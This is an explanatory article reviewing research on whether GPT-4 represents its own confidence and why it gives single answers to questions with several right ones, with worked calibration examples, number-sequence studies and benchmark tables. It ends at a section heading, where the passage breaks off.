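# Does GPT-4 represent its own confidence, and does that explain why it leaves out alternative answers?

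## The question, the basic concepts and the access there is to GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a question has several right answers, GPT-4 usually gives only one. It may do so because it has an internal confidence, a state inside the model that tracks how likely its answer is to be right, and gives a single answer when that confidence is high. Or it may do so out of habit, whatever its confidence. A single answer is a sign that the model is fairly sure only if confidence governs the behaviour.

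A user gives the model the sequence 7, 11, 15 and asks for the next number, and the model answers 19. The rule 4x + 3, starting at x = 1, gives 7, 11, 15, 19. Another rule multiplies x by 3 and combines the result with 3 by a bitwise "or", which writes both numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever either has a 1. Starting at x = 2, this rule gives 7, 11, 15, 15. So 15 is also a right answer, but the reply does not mention it. The sequence comes from Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, who told the models in advance which eight families of rules were allowed. Without such a limit, a rule can be found for any next number.

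### Four accounts of the omission

The simplest explanation is that the model never computed 15. Bitwise operations are unusual, and a network that has found 4x + 3 may not represent the bitwise rule at all. On this not-computed account, the model omits 15 because of a limit in its ability, not because it is withholding an answer it has computed.

On the fixed-rule account, the model computed both 15 and 19 but left out 15 because it was trained to give one answer. This rule doesn't depend on confidence, so the model would leave out 15 even if it were almost as confident in 15 as in 19.

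The most-probable-answer account does not require the model to assess its own answer. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and the software picks the most likely one. This explains why the reply gave 19 rather than 15. It does not explain why the reply stopped there, because "19, or 15 under another rule" is also a possible text. The account has to add that such continuations were rare in the text the model learned from, or that later training made them rare. The second addition brings it close to the fixed-rule account.

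According to the confidence account, GPT-4's internal estimate of how likely it is to be right determines whether its reply mentions other answers. It replies "19" when the estimate is high and "19, though 15 is possible" when the estimate is low.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies a distinction from the neuroscience of decisions to language models. In a first-order system, confidence is a direct readout of the signal that produced the decision, which for a language model means the probabilities of the words it chose. In a second-order system, a separate computation evaluates the decision and draws on partly independent signals. Only a second-order system can recognise an error after committing to it, because in a first-order system the same signal determines both the answer and the confidence. The most-probable-answer account loosely fits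 a first-order system, and the confidence account loosely fits a second-order one. But a model could use just the probability of its most probable answer as the estimate that determines whether it mentions others, so finding that confidence is only output probability would not refute the confidence account.

One account need not cover every case, since the model may fail to compute the alternative for one sequence and compute but omit it for another. Slides from the same project, *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency*, frame the problem as whether a model will list every response it has "thought of". Bartsch and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, usually assigned substantial probability to correct alternative numbers. For that model and task, this is evidence against the view that the alternatives are not computed.

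### From text to probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. At each step the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a token k with logit z<sub>k</sub>,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the model has just read 7, 11, 15. The calculation below uses made-up logits.

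| Next token | Logit | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.0 | 0.867 | −0.143 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 0.117 | −2.143 |
| 18 | 0.0 | 0.016 | −4.143 |

The column of probabilities is the model's output distribution, and the log probability of each entry is its natural logarithm. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the reply is always 19. If the software samples from the distribution, 15 appears about 12 times in 100. Either way, the reply contains only one number, so a user who sees "19" cannot tell that 15 had a probability of 0.117. Withholding alternatives means giving one answer without mentioning others to which the model assigns non-negligible probability, as in this example.

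The network turns its input into logits through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, and a final matrix multiplication turns the last layer's activations into logits. Anything the model represents about its own answer has to be somewhere in these numbers. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from activations. For example, if a layer had just three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, a linear probe with weights 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2 would multiply each activation by its weight and add the results to get 1.6. The logistic function converts this to 0.83, the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Researchers can also change the activations, which is called steering. They add a chosen vector to them while the model runs and observe whether its behaviour changes.

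Training shapes all of these numbers, and GPT-4's training had two stages. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next token in public and licensed documents. It then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge replies and further training makes the kinds they prefer more probable. All training after the text-prediction stage is called post-training.

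Post-training makes output probabilities harder to interpret. Suppose that after training on text prediction, the model gives 19 a probability of 0.60 and 15 a probability of 0.30, and that the human judges prefer short, definite replies. Post-training might then change these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.03, although the model has learned nothing new about sequences. The low probability for 15 would reflect the judges' preference. Bartsch and colleagues allowed for this by assuming only that a higher probability means a higher degree of belief.

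### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two different ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence p:

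$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into M bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

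For example, 100 answers might be split into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and 48 are right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, and 22 are right, so its accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the answers, and a perfect score is 0. Here it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

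Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually report it as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

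A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gives 0.8 for every answer and is right 80% of the time, it has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its scores don't help pick out the errors. If it gives 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one, it has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated if half its answers are wrong. Readers need discrimination to know which replies to check, and they also need calibration if they want to act on "90% sure".

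Guo and colleagues found that large image classifiers of their day were overconfident, while a much smaller, older network was not. They also found that dividing all the logits by a single fitted number, called temperature scaling, removed most of the calibration error on most datasets. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was highly calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and considerably less so afterwards. This is direct evidence that GPT-4's output probabilities once carried good information about correctness, but it does not show whether any part of the network used that information.

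### Uncertainty, ambiguity and abstention

Uncertainty depends on the model's knowledge, whereas a question is ambiguous if it has more than one right answer. If a user asks for a prime number under 10, the model can be certain that 7 is correct and also that 2, 3 and 5 are.

The output distribution does not separate missing knowledge from variation that belongs to the task. Statisticians call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the model puts 0.40 on 7, 0.25 on 5, 0.20 on 3 and 0.15 on 2, and all four numbers are correct answers. Its confidence in whichever number it gives should be 1.0. Now suppose it puts the same four probabilities on four possible years for an obscure battle. Only one year can be right, so if the model is calibrated, its confidence in the most probable year should be 0.4. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) applies this distinction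 to language models and notes that a model may know the answer and still produce several valid responses.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), by researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and elsewhere, examines how much trouble this causes in practice. The researchers wrote 539 matched sets of three questions. Each set has one version with a single right answer, one with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and one too vague to answer without clarification. They ran 16 methods of estimating uncertainty on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and on four open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters. They scored each method by how well it ranked good answers above bad ones, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for an ideal one.

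All 16 methods did worse when several answers were right. Averaged over the five models, the score for the probability of the generated text fell from 0.58 to 0.42. The score for verbal confidence, which is the confidence a model reports in words or numbers when asked, fell furthest, from 0.61 to 0.26. For the methods that use probabilities or repeated samples, *Why Don't You Know?* gives the same explanation as in the prime-number case. Probability spreads over the valid answers, and the methods measure that spread as uncertainty. The study calls this output variability and uses "ambiguity" only for questions that are too vague. The study did not test GPT-4, but the argument depends only on how output distributions work.

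The confidence account has to define what the model is confident about, because an answer can be right without being the only right answer. If a user asks for the prime number under 10, a model that mentions alternatives only when it doubts its own answer could say "7" and stop, even if it knows that 2, 3 and 5 are also correct. That reply is often what the user wants. For a confidence estimate to prompt the model to mention the other three, it would have to track whether the answer is unique, but most research on model confidence measures correctness.

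A model that abstains declines to give any answer, whereas a model that withholds alternatives gives one answer and omits the rest. Doubt about correctness is a good reason to abstain from naming the year of the battle, but not from naming a prime number, where there are more alternatives than anyone needs. Researchers have studied abstention much more closely than the omission of alternatives, partly because abstentions are easy to count, and their results do not automatically apply to omission.

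### Decoding, use and report

Statements that a model "has" confidence often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that an observer can decode confidence from the model's output distribution or activations. The second is that the model uses this information, so changing the confidence signal changes what the model does. The third is that the model can accurately report its confidence when asked.

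Decoding is the weakest of these, because a probe can predict from activations whether an answer is right by picking up on the difficulty of the question, even if no later step in the network depends on the feature it found. Showing that the network uses the feature requires an intervention. For this reason, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to see whether it would abstain more or less often.

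A model's activations can give a better estimate of whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. On the same questions, linear probes on the activations reached AUROC values between 0.6 and 0.8, while the stated percentages were near chance. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which also used open models, found that probes gave better confidence estimates than the models' own statements in all three subject areas tested. Probes have an advantage because researchers train them on examples marked right or wrong, while the models state their confidence without that training. Even so, a poor verbal report is weak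 evidence that a model has no internal confidence.

A model can also use its confidence without reporting it accurately. It might hedge more when its confidence is low, yet give a useless percentage when asked. The reverse is also possible, where a model gives a good percentage on request but never uses the same information in an ordinary reply. The confidence account of the missing 15 is correct only if GPT-4 uses its confidence when deciding what to include, and neither a successful probe nor a well-calibrated percentage would establish that.

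### GPT-4's versions and the access that remains

Testing whether a model uses a representation, in the strict sense, requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the network, and OpenAI never released GPT-4's. OpenAI also left the model's architecture, size, training compute and the way its training data was constructed out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. Outside researchers have therefore been unable to publish a probe or a steering experiment on GPT-4's activations.

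Researchers outside OpenAI worked through its API, which lets other programs send text to a model and receive replies. Access varied by model. In 2023 Bartsch and colleagues could obtain log probabilities only from text-davinci-003, and only for the top five tokens, so they based their GPT-4 results on its written answers. Kumaran and colleagues read log probabilities through the API for GPT-4o, a later model, in their work on abstention.

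That access is now ending. OpenAI offered GPT-4 as a series of dated snapshots and has retired them in stages. It scheduled gpt-4-0613, the last snapshot of the original GPT-4, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. By November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included GPT-4, and it gave 14 January 2027 as the date for the two remaining general GPT-4o snapshots. The independent tracker endoflife.date lists GPT-4 support as having ended on 23 October.

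| Snapshot | Shutdown in OpenAI's API |
|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI removed the models from ChatGPT earlier, GPT-4 in 2025 and GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, a date it had announced two weeks before (OpenAI, 2026). It says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. Otherwise, no one outside OpenAI can now put a new question to GPT-4, so the evidence about it consists of what people recorded while it ran.

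Despite its name, GPT-4o is a separate model from GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single network trained end to end on text, images and audio. It matched GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, on English text and code. Models with similar scores can still differ internally, and post-training changed GPT-4's calibration while leaving its exam results almost the same. A finding about GPT-4o is therefore indirect evidence about GPT-4, drawn from a closely related model. GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model in *Why Don't You Know?*, is also a separate model.

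Researchers who study activations have to use open-weight models such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI released two of its own, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, but it has published too little about GPT-4 for anyone outside the company to tell how closely they resemble it.

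## Behaviour on questions with several right answers

Bartsch and colleagues used number sequences to test GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 snapshot) directly on questions with more than one right answer. Number sequences suit this test because researchers can list every right answer once they fix the permitted rules, which is rarely possible for questions in ordinary language.

### How the sequences work

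The eight permitted families of rules include adding a constant to a multiple of x, raising to a power, taking a remainder and the bitwise "or". Each family has two blanks, and filling them with whole numbers from 0 to 4 gave 197 rules. A program then searched for pairs of rules that produce the same opening numbers but differ on the next one. The two rules in a pair could start at different values of x.

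The two rules behind 7, 11, 15 are 4x + 3, starting at x = 1, and "3x or 3", starting at x = 2:

| Position | 4x + 3 | 3x or 3, in binary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 × 1 + 3 = 7 | 0110 or 0011 = 0111 | 7 |
| 2nd | 4 × 2 + 3 = 11 | 1001 or 0011 = 1011 | 11 |
| 3rd | 4 × 3 + 3 = 15 | 1100 or 0011 = 1111 | 15 |
| 4th | 4 × 4 + 3 = 19 | 1111 or 0011 = 1111 | 15 |

The second rule gives 15 twice because 3 × 5 is 15, which is 1111 in binary, and "or" can't add any more 1s to it.

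The researchers gave each model the list of families, a note that a sequence may start at any x, and several solved examples. They asked for the next number in one conversation and for the rule, written as a line of Python code, in a separate one. They used greedy decoding for both.

The request for a number was "Complete the next number and only the next number." A reply of "19" follows this instruction, so we can't infer from it whether GPT-4 would have mentioned 15 if it had been free to. The main experiments measure which answer the model picks and how consistently it picks it.

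### Agreement between the number and the rule

Bartsch and colleagues checked whether the rule given in one conversation generates the sequence followed by the number given in the other. They also measured accuracy on sequences with only one right continuation.

| Model | Right number (%) | Right rule (%) | Number and rule agree (%) | Agreement expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.0 | 31.2 | 66.9 | 8.5 |
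| gpt-3.5-turbo | 77.6 | 50.3 | 74.7 | 10.0 |
| gpt-4 | 78.6 | 59.1 | 82.2 | 15.2 |

The chance figure assumes that a model of the same accuracy picks at random among the valid answers, independently in each conversation. A model that favours simple rules will score far above this baseline because it will choose 4x + 3 both times, whether or not it has also computed the bitwise rule. So the 82% shows that GPT-4's choice is stable, but not how many answers it was choosing from.

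On four-number sequences in ordinary decimal notation, 70% of GPT-4's rules were correct and agreed with the number it gave, 2% were correct but disagreed with it, and 26% were incorrect and disagreed. Most disagreements were therefore errors, and few can have come from switching between two right answers. Its choice between right answers was less stable when the task was harder. On two-number sequences written in binary, 19% of the rules were correct and agreed with the number, while 15% were correct and disagreed.

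The researchers also showed each model a sequence and a rule that it had produced and asked whether the two were consistent, yes or no. The other models tended to call mismatched pairs consistent, but GPT-4 underestimated its own consistency. According to the project's slides, *Introspective Truthfulness in LLMs via Self-Consistency*, 97% of the pairs that GPT-4 called consistent were consistent, but it recognised only 82% of the consistent pairs, compared with 98% for gpt-3.5-turbo.

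Bartsch and colleagues interpret this as GPT-4 being poorly calibrated about its own behaviour. However, the question did not mention that GPT-4 had written the sequence and the rule. It had to check arithmetic, sometimes including bitwise operations, and reply with a single letter. Its mistakes may have occurred because this is hard to do without written working, so they are weak evidence about whether it can assess its own state.

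### Instructions to choose at random

If GPT-4 has both 19 and 15 available, telling it to choose at random should sometimes produce a number that doesn't match the rule. Bartsch and colleagues compared three instructions: give a matching number and rule, give the most likely answer, or choose at random if several answers are possible. The instruction made little difference to how often GPT-4's number and rule agreed. The researchers had expected agreement to vary if the models were computing several continuations and dropping all but one, so at first sight the result counts against that view.

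This result is weak evidence because the decoding was greedy. If the instruction to choose at random had changed GPT-4's probabilities to 0.55 for 19 and 0.45 for 15, the software would still have returned 19 every time.

Sampling might not have helped either. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models newer than GPT-4, but not GPT-4 itself, to reply "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. They made 100 separate calls for each probability. All eight models nearly always gave whichever answer had the higher requested probability. When asked for "1" 45% of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 2% of calls. Raising Gemini's sampling temperature to its maximum, which spreads probability more evenly over the tokens, made almost no difference.

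The requested probability overrode even strong preferences for particular words. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to choose between "sun" and "moon" with equal probability, it chose "sun" almost every time. When it was asked to choose "sun" with 49% probability, it never chose "sun".

In another task, a fragment of RNA matched two genes equally well. Earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times, so the best policy was to choose A 40% of the time. All five models tested worked this out in their replies but almost never chose A. A model can state a 40/60 split correctly and still almost always choose the more likely option. GPT-4 might likewise have answered 19 every time even if it had put considerable weight on 15.

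These results fit the explanation that 19 appears because it is the most probable answer. They don't explain why 15 isn't mentioned, since the replies about the RNA fragment discussed both genes before choosing one.

### Reading unspoken alternatives from probabilities

To find alternatives that a model doesn't write, Bartsch and colleagues looked at its output distribution. Let S be the sequence and C the set of right continuations. A right alternative c′ counts as computed if it is more probable than every wrong number z:

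$$P(c' \mid S) > P(z \mid S) \quad \text{for all } z \notin C$$

With the made-up probabilities in the previous section, the sequence 7, 11, 15 passes this test because 15 has a probability of 0.117 and the wrong answer 18 has only 0.016. The sequence would fail if 18 had a probability of 0.2.

The researchers ran the test on text-davinci-003, the only model whose probabilities they could read, using 40 rules that generate ambiguous sequences. A sequence failed the test if a wrong number was among the five most probable tokens and a correct alternative was not. The pass rate ranged from roughly 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how many solved examples the prompt contained and which families of rules they came from.

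The test compares ranks and ignores how large the probabilities are. The median log probability was about −13.8 for right numbers that the model did not choose and −20.7 for wrong ones, or about one in a million and one in a billion. The typical right alternative was therefore about a thousand times as probable as the typical wrong number. But its probability was still far below the 0.117 in the made-up example, and an answer that improbable would almost never appear in a sample. Bartsch and colleagues call the probability of the alternatives "non-trivial", which is true only in comparison with wrong answers.

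The results for rules were much weaker. The researchers turned the rules into multiple-choice options so that one token would identify each, and the best pass rate was 0.3. So text-davinci-003 often ranked the right alternative number highly without doing the same for the rule that generates it. This may be because rules are harder to compute. The researchers also could not rule out that the model ranked some continuations highly because they are common in the training text. For instance, 15 might gain probability after 7, 11, 15 without any bitwise calculation, because number lists often repeat their last entry.

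It is hard to say how far this carries over to GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate on the sequences, so it was probably better able to compute alternatives. But its post-training might have made its output probabilities understate the alternatives it had computed.

### Listing alternatives on request

Bartsch and colleagues also showed the models four to ten solved examples and asked them to list up to five possible answers. They scored the lists by precision, the share of listed answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that are listed. For example, if a model lists 19 and 23 as possible next numbers in the sequence 7, 11, 15, and the right answers are 19 and 15, both scores are 0.5.

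Precision was generally high, although text-davinci-003 listed many wrong rules. Recall was much lower, reaching at most 0.41 for numbers and 0.49 for rules. The older text-davinci-003 had the highest recall for rules, with GPT-4 close behind, so more capable models did not clearly list more of the right answers. More examples raised recall, but the prompt could not hold more than ten.

GPT-4 can therefore write some right alternatives that it leaves out when asked for only one number, so a lack of ability does not explain the omission for those sequences. But more than half of the right numbers were missing even from the lists, and the simplest explanation for these is still that GPT-4 did not compute them.

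A model that can list an alternative may not have computed it when it gave a single answer. Each number it writes becomes part of its input, so writing a list gives it more steps to find another rule. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied models whose activations they could inspect and traced how they list facts, such as the cities of a country. The model first raises the probability of all the answers, including ones it has already given. Attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, then lowers the probability of the earlier answers, and other layers strengthen this effect.

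If GPT-4 works in the same way, several answers are active before it writes the first one. But recalling a country's cities is quite different from finding a bitwise rule, and the other answers may be active only because the prompt asks for a list.

The sequence study is evidence against the not-computed account for alternatives that GPT-4 can list, and for many of the numbers in text-davinci-003's output distribution. It is consistent with the most-probable-answer account, which predicts a stable choice of 19. It is also consistent with the fixed-rule account but hardly tests it, because a model with no habit of giving single answers would also follow an instruction to write only one number. The study did not test the confidence account. That would require comparing how often GPT-4 mentions alternatives at high and low confidence, in replies where it is free to mention them.

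### Facts on which sources disagree

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) later gave models that freedom in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They collected 1,094 questions on which published sources give two different answers. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. They checked that each answer had independent support, then asked 32 models to answer the questions from memory. The prompt told the models to state every value they recalled if reputable sources disagreed, and to give a single value only if they knew just one.

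GPT-4 was not among the 32. These were the results for the OpenAI models:

| Model | Both answers (%) | Only one (%) | Neither, or a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 45.0 | 52.2 | 2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.5 | 53.0 | 24.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.1 | 49.3 | 41.6 |

The best model, the open-weight Kimi-K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions. So even strong models that almost always recalled one documented answer left out the other about half the time, despite an explicit invitation to include it.

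Missing knowledge accounts for some of this. Pan and colleagues counted how many documents in a large web collection supported each answer. When support for the less common answer was one standard deviation higher, the rate of complete replies was about 15 percentage points higher. More support for the more common answer was mainly associated with a larger share of replies that gave only one answer. These results are correlations, and the collection is a proxy for the models' training data, which developers generally do not disclose.

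The confidence account predicts the same pattern. A model that has seen an answer more often is likely to be more confident in it, and so more likely to mention it.

Comparing the same model with and without extended reasoning gives better evidence that models leave out answers they have stored. With reasoning on, the share of questions for which GPT-5.6-Sol gave both answers rose by 14 percentage points. High reasoning effort raised that share by 13 points for gpt-oss-120b. Each model's weights are the same in both conditions, so it must already have stored many of the answers it left out when it reasoned less.

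Reasoning can also lead a model to leave out an alternative answer. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-4B gave both 4 and 5 August 1962 as reported dates of Marilyn Monroe's death when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it gave only 5 August and denied that any reputable source reports a different date. This is one pair of sampled replies, so the difference might be due to chance. Across all the questions, reasoning lowered the model's rate of complete replies by only 0.4 percentage points.

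Unlike the ambiguous number sequences, these questions don't have two right answers. Mother Teresa had one birth date, and the models that mentioned 27 August usually explained that it was the day of her baptism. A model that is confident in 26 August has some reason to leave out the other date, even though the prompt asks for it. The benchmark counts that reply as incomplete. It doesn't measure the model's confidence in either date, so it can't distinguish omissions due to confidence from omissions due to habit.

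### Summaries of a model's own answers

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) compared what 20 open-weight models write about their possible answers with the answers they give when sampled repeatedly. The questions tested general knowledge, and most have one right answer, so variation in the replies mainly reflects uncertainty.

A good summary should contain the same information as a large set of sampled answers. To test this, the researchers draw 50 answers from the model, then draw another and hide one of its words. A second model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, predicts the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. The closer the two predictions are, the better the summary. In symbols, the score is

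$$m = \mathbb{E}\left[ W_1\bigl( p(B_i \mid Q, s, B_{-i}),\; p(B_i \mid Q, A, B_{-i}) \bigr) \right]$$

Here Q is the question, s the summary, A the set of 50 answers, B<sub>i</sub> the hidden word and B<sub>−i</sub> the rest of the extra answer. W<sub>1</sub> is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The score averages this distance over many words, answers and questions, and lower is better.

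In the researchers' example, the question is who the first Australian prime minister was, and the hidden word is the surname after "Edmund". The second model assigns 0.70 to Barton and 0.28 to Deakin when given the summary, and 0.78 and 0.18 when given the sampled answers, so the summary slightly overstates the probability of Deakin.

In 93% of comparisons, the score ranked a complete summary above an accurate one that left out some possibilities or details, so it is sensitive to missing alternatives. Its rankings also agreed with people's preferences almost as well as those people agreed with one another.

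The researchers compared four kinds of reply: an ordinary single answer, a summary the model wrote when asked for all the possibilities, a summary it wrote after reasoning step by step, and a summary of 20 sampled answers supplied in the prompt. The table gives some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Single answer | Summary on request | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
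|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B Instruct | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |

Asking a model for the possible answers did not give a more faithful account of its answer distribution than its single answer did, except in three smaller models, where the gain was one or two points. Models trained to reason at length did no better, and fine-tuning one model on good summaries did not help it with new questions. Summaries of sampled answers were more faithful than the single answer in nearly every case. The models could therefore describe a set of answers they were shown, but could not accurately describe their own distribution in one pass.

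A single answer is a strong baseline for summarising a model's answer distribution, because many distributions contain only one answer. Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on half the questions, and a single answer is the ideal summary for those. A model asked to list possibilities may add some it would almost never give.

Kirchhof and colleagues checked how often this happened with the step-by-step summaries of Qwen2.5 72B, by sorting questions according to whether the sampled answers agreed and whether the summary mentioned more than one answer:

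| | Summary gives one answer (%) | Summary gives several (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers agree | 18 | 36 |
| Sampled answers differ | 7 | 39 |

The summary included several answers for 67% of the questions on which the samples agreed, and for 85% of those on which they differed. If the spread of the model's answers determined whether it mentioned alternatives, the first figure would be close to zero and the second close to 100%. The instruction to consider the possibilities seems to have mattered more than the spread. In an ordinary reply, without that instruction, the spread might have more influence.

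## Confidence measured from output probabilities and repeated sampling

Kirchhof and colleagues compared a model's summaries with the answers it gave when sampled repeatedly. Repeated sampling can also measure confidence, because a model that gives the same answer nearly every time has an output distribution concentrated on that answer. If an API returns log probabilities, researchers can measure this concentration from a single run. Neither method requires asking the model how confident it is.

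### Three scores from one distribution

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case, because one letter stands for each answer and a single token therefore carries the whole choice. Researchers take the probabilities of the valid letters and divide each by their sum. This removes the probability that chat models put on opening words such as "Certainly". If the M rescaled probabilities, from highest to lowest, are p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>M</sub>, three common scores are

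$$\text{top probability} = p_1, \qquad \text{margin} = p_1 - p_2, \qquad H = -\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

H is the normalised entropy used in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026). It measures how spread out the probability is across the answers, from 0 when one answer has all of it to 1 when all the answers are equally probable, so a high entropy means low confidence. The first row of this table uses the made-up probabilities for the sequence 7, 11, 15.

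| Probabilities | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The last two rows have the same top probability, but margin and entropy rank them in opposite orders. The model is less confident in the second row by margin, because two answers tie, and less confident in the third by entropy, because the probability is spread over all four answers. A question with two right answers could easily produce the second row, so the margin is more relevant to whether a model leaves out alternatives. Most calibration studies use the top probability because their goal is to predict whether the chosen answer is right.

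### GPT-4's calibration in 2023

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. It counted the probabilities of all the options, including those the model did not choose. The expected calibration error, the average gap between probability and accuracy, was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. These figures date from March 2023.

The same year, Nori, King and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI examined the released model's probabilities on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), they added 25 to the logit of each option letter, which made every other token practically impossible without changing the letters' probabilities relative to one another. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55%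 for answers with a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 was thus worse calibrated than its own pretrained version but much better than the model it replaced. The 93% comes from a single bin, so it doesn't measure GPT-4's accuracy at lower probabilities. The pretrained version also scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher on the medical benchmarks, whereas OpenAI had found almost no difference between the two versions on its own set of exams.

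### Temperature scaling

The temperature T divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the distribution flatter. Suppose four answers have logits 10, 6, 4 and 2:

| Answer | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| B | 6 | 0.018 | 0.22 |
| C | 4 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| D | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |

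Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the logits, so A stays first and the model's accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose T by finding the value that makes the probabilities best fit the results on questions with known answers. If the model is right on 57% of the questions where it gives a probability of 0.98, a temperature near 4.1 corrects the overconfidence on questions like this one.

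In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), fitting a single number, the temperature, reduced Llama 3's calibration error from 0.281 to 0.100 on MMLU and from 0.196 to 0.023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On TruthfulQA, which pairs true statements with tempting false ones, the error was still 0.245, down from 0.462. A single temperature adjusts all the questions in the same way, so it can't fix a model that is overconfident about only some kinds of question.

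GPT-4o's probabilities needed this kind of correction. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave its answer a probability of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and that the smaller GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7%. After recalibration, GPT-4o's error was at most 0.048 on any of the benchmarks. Kumaran and colleagues used calibrated GPT-4o probabilities to predict when the model would abstain.

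Under temperature scaling, whether a model counts as withholding alternatives also depends partly on the temperature that researchers treat as correct. At T = 1, answer B has a probability of 0.018 and looks negligible. At T = 4.1, its probability is 0.22, so a reply that leaves it out is withholding a serious alternative, even though the network's computation is the same.

### Answers of more than one token

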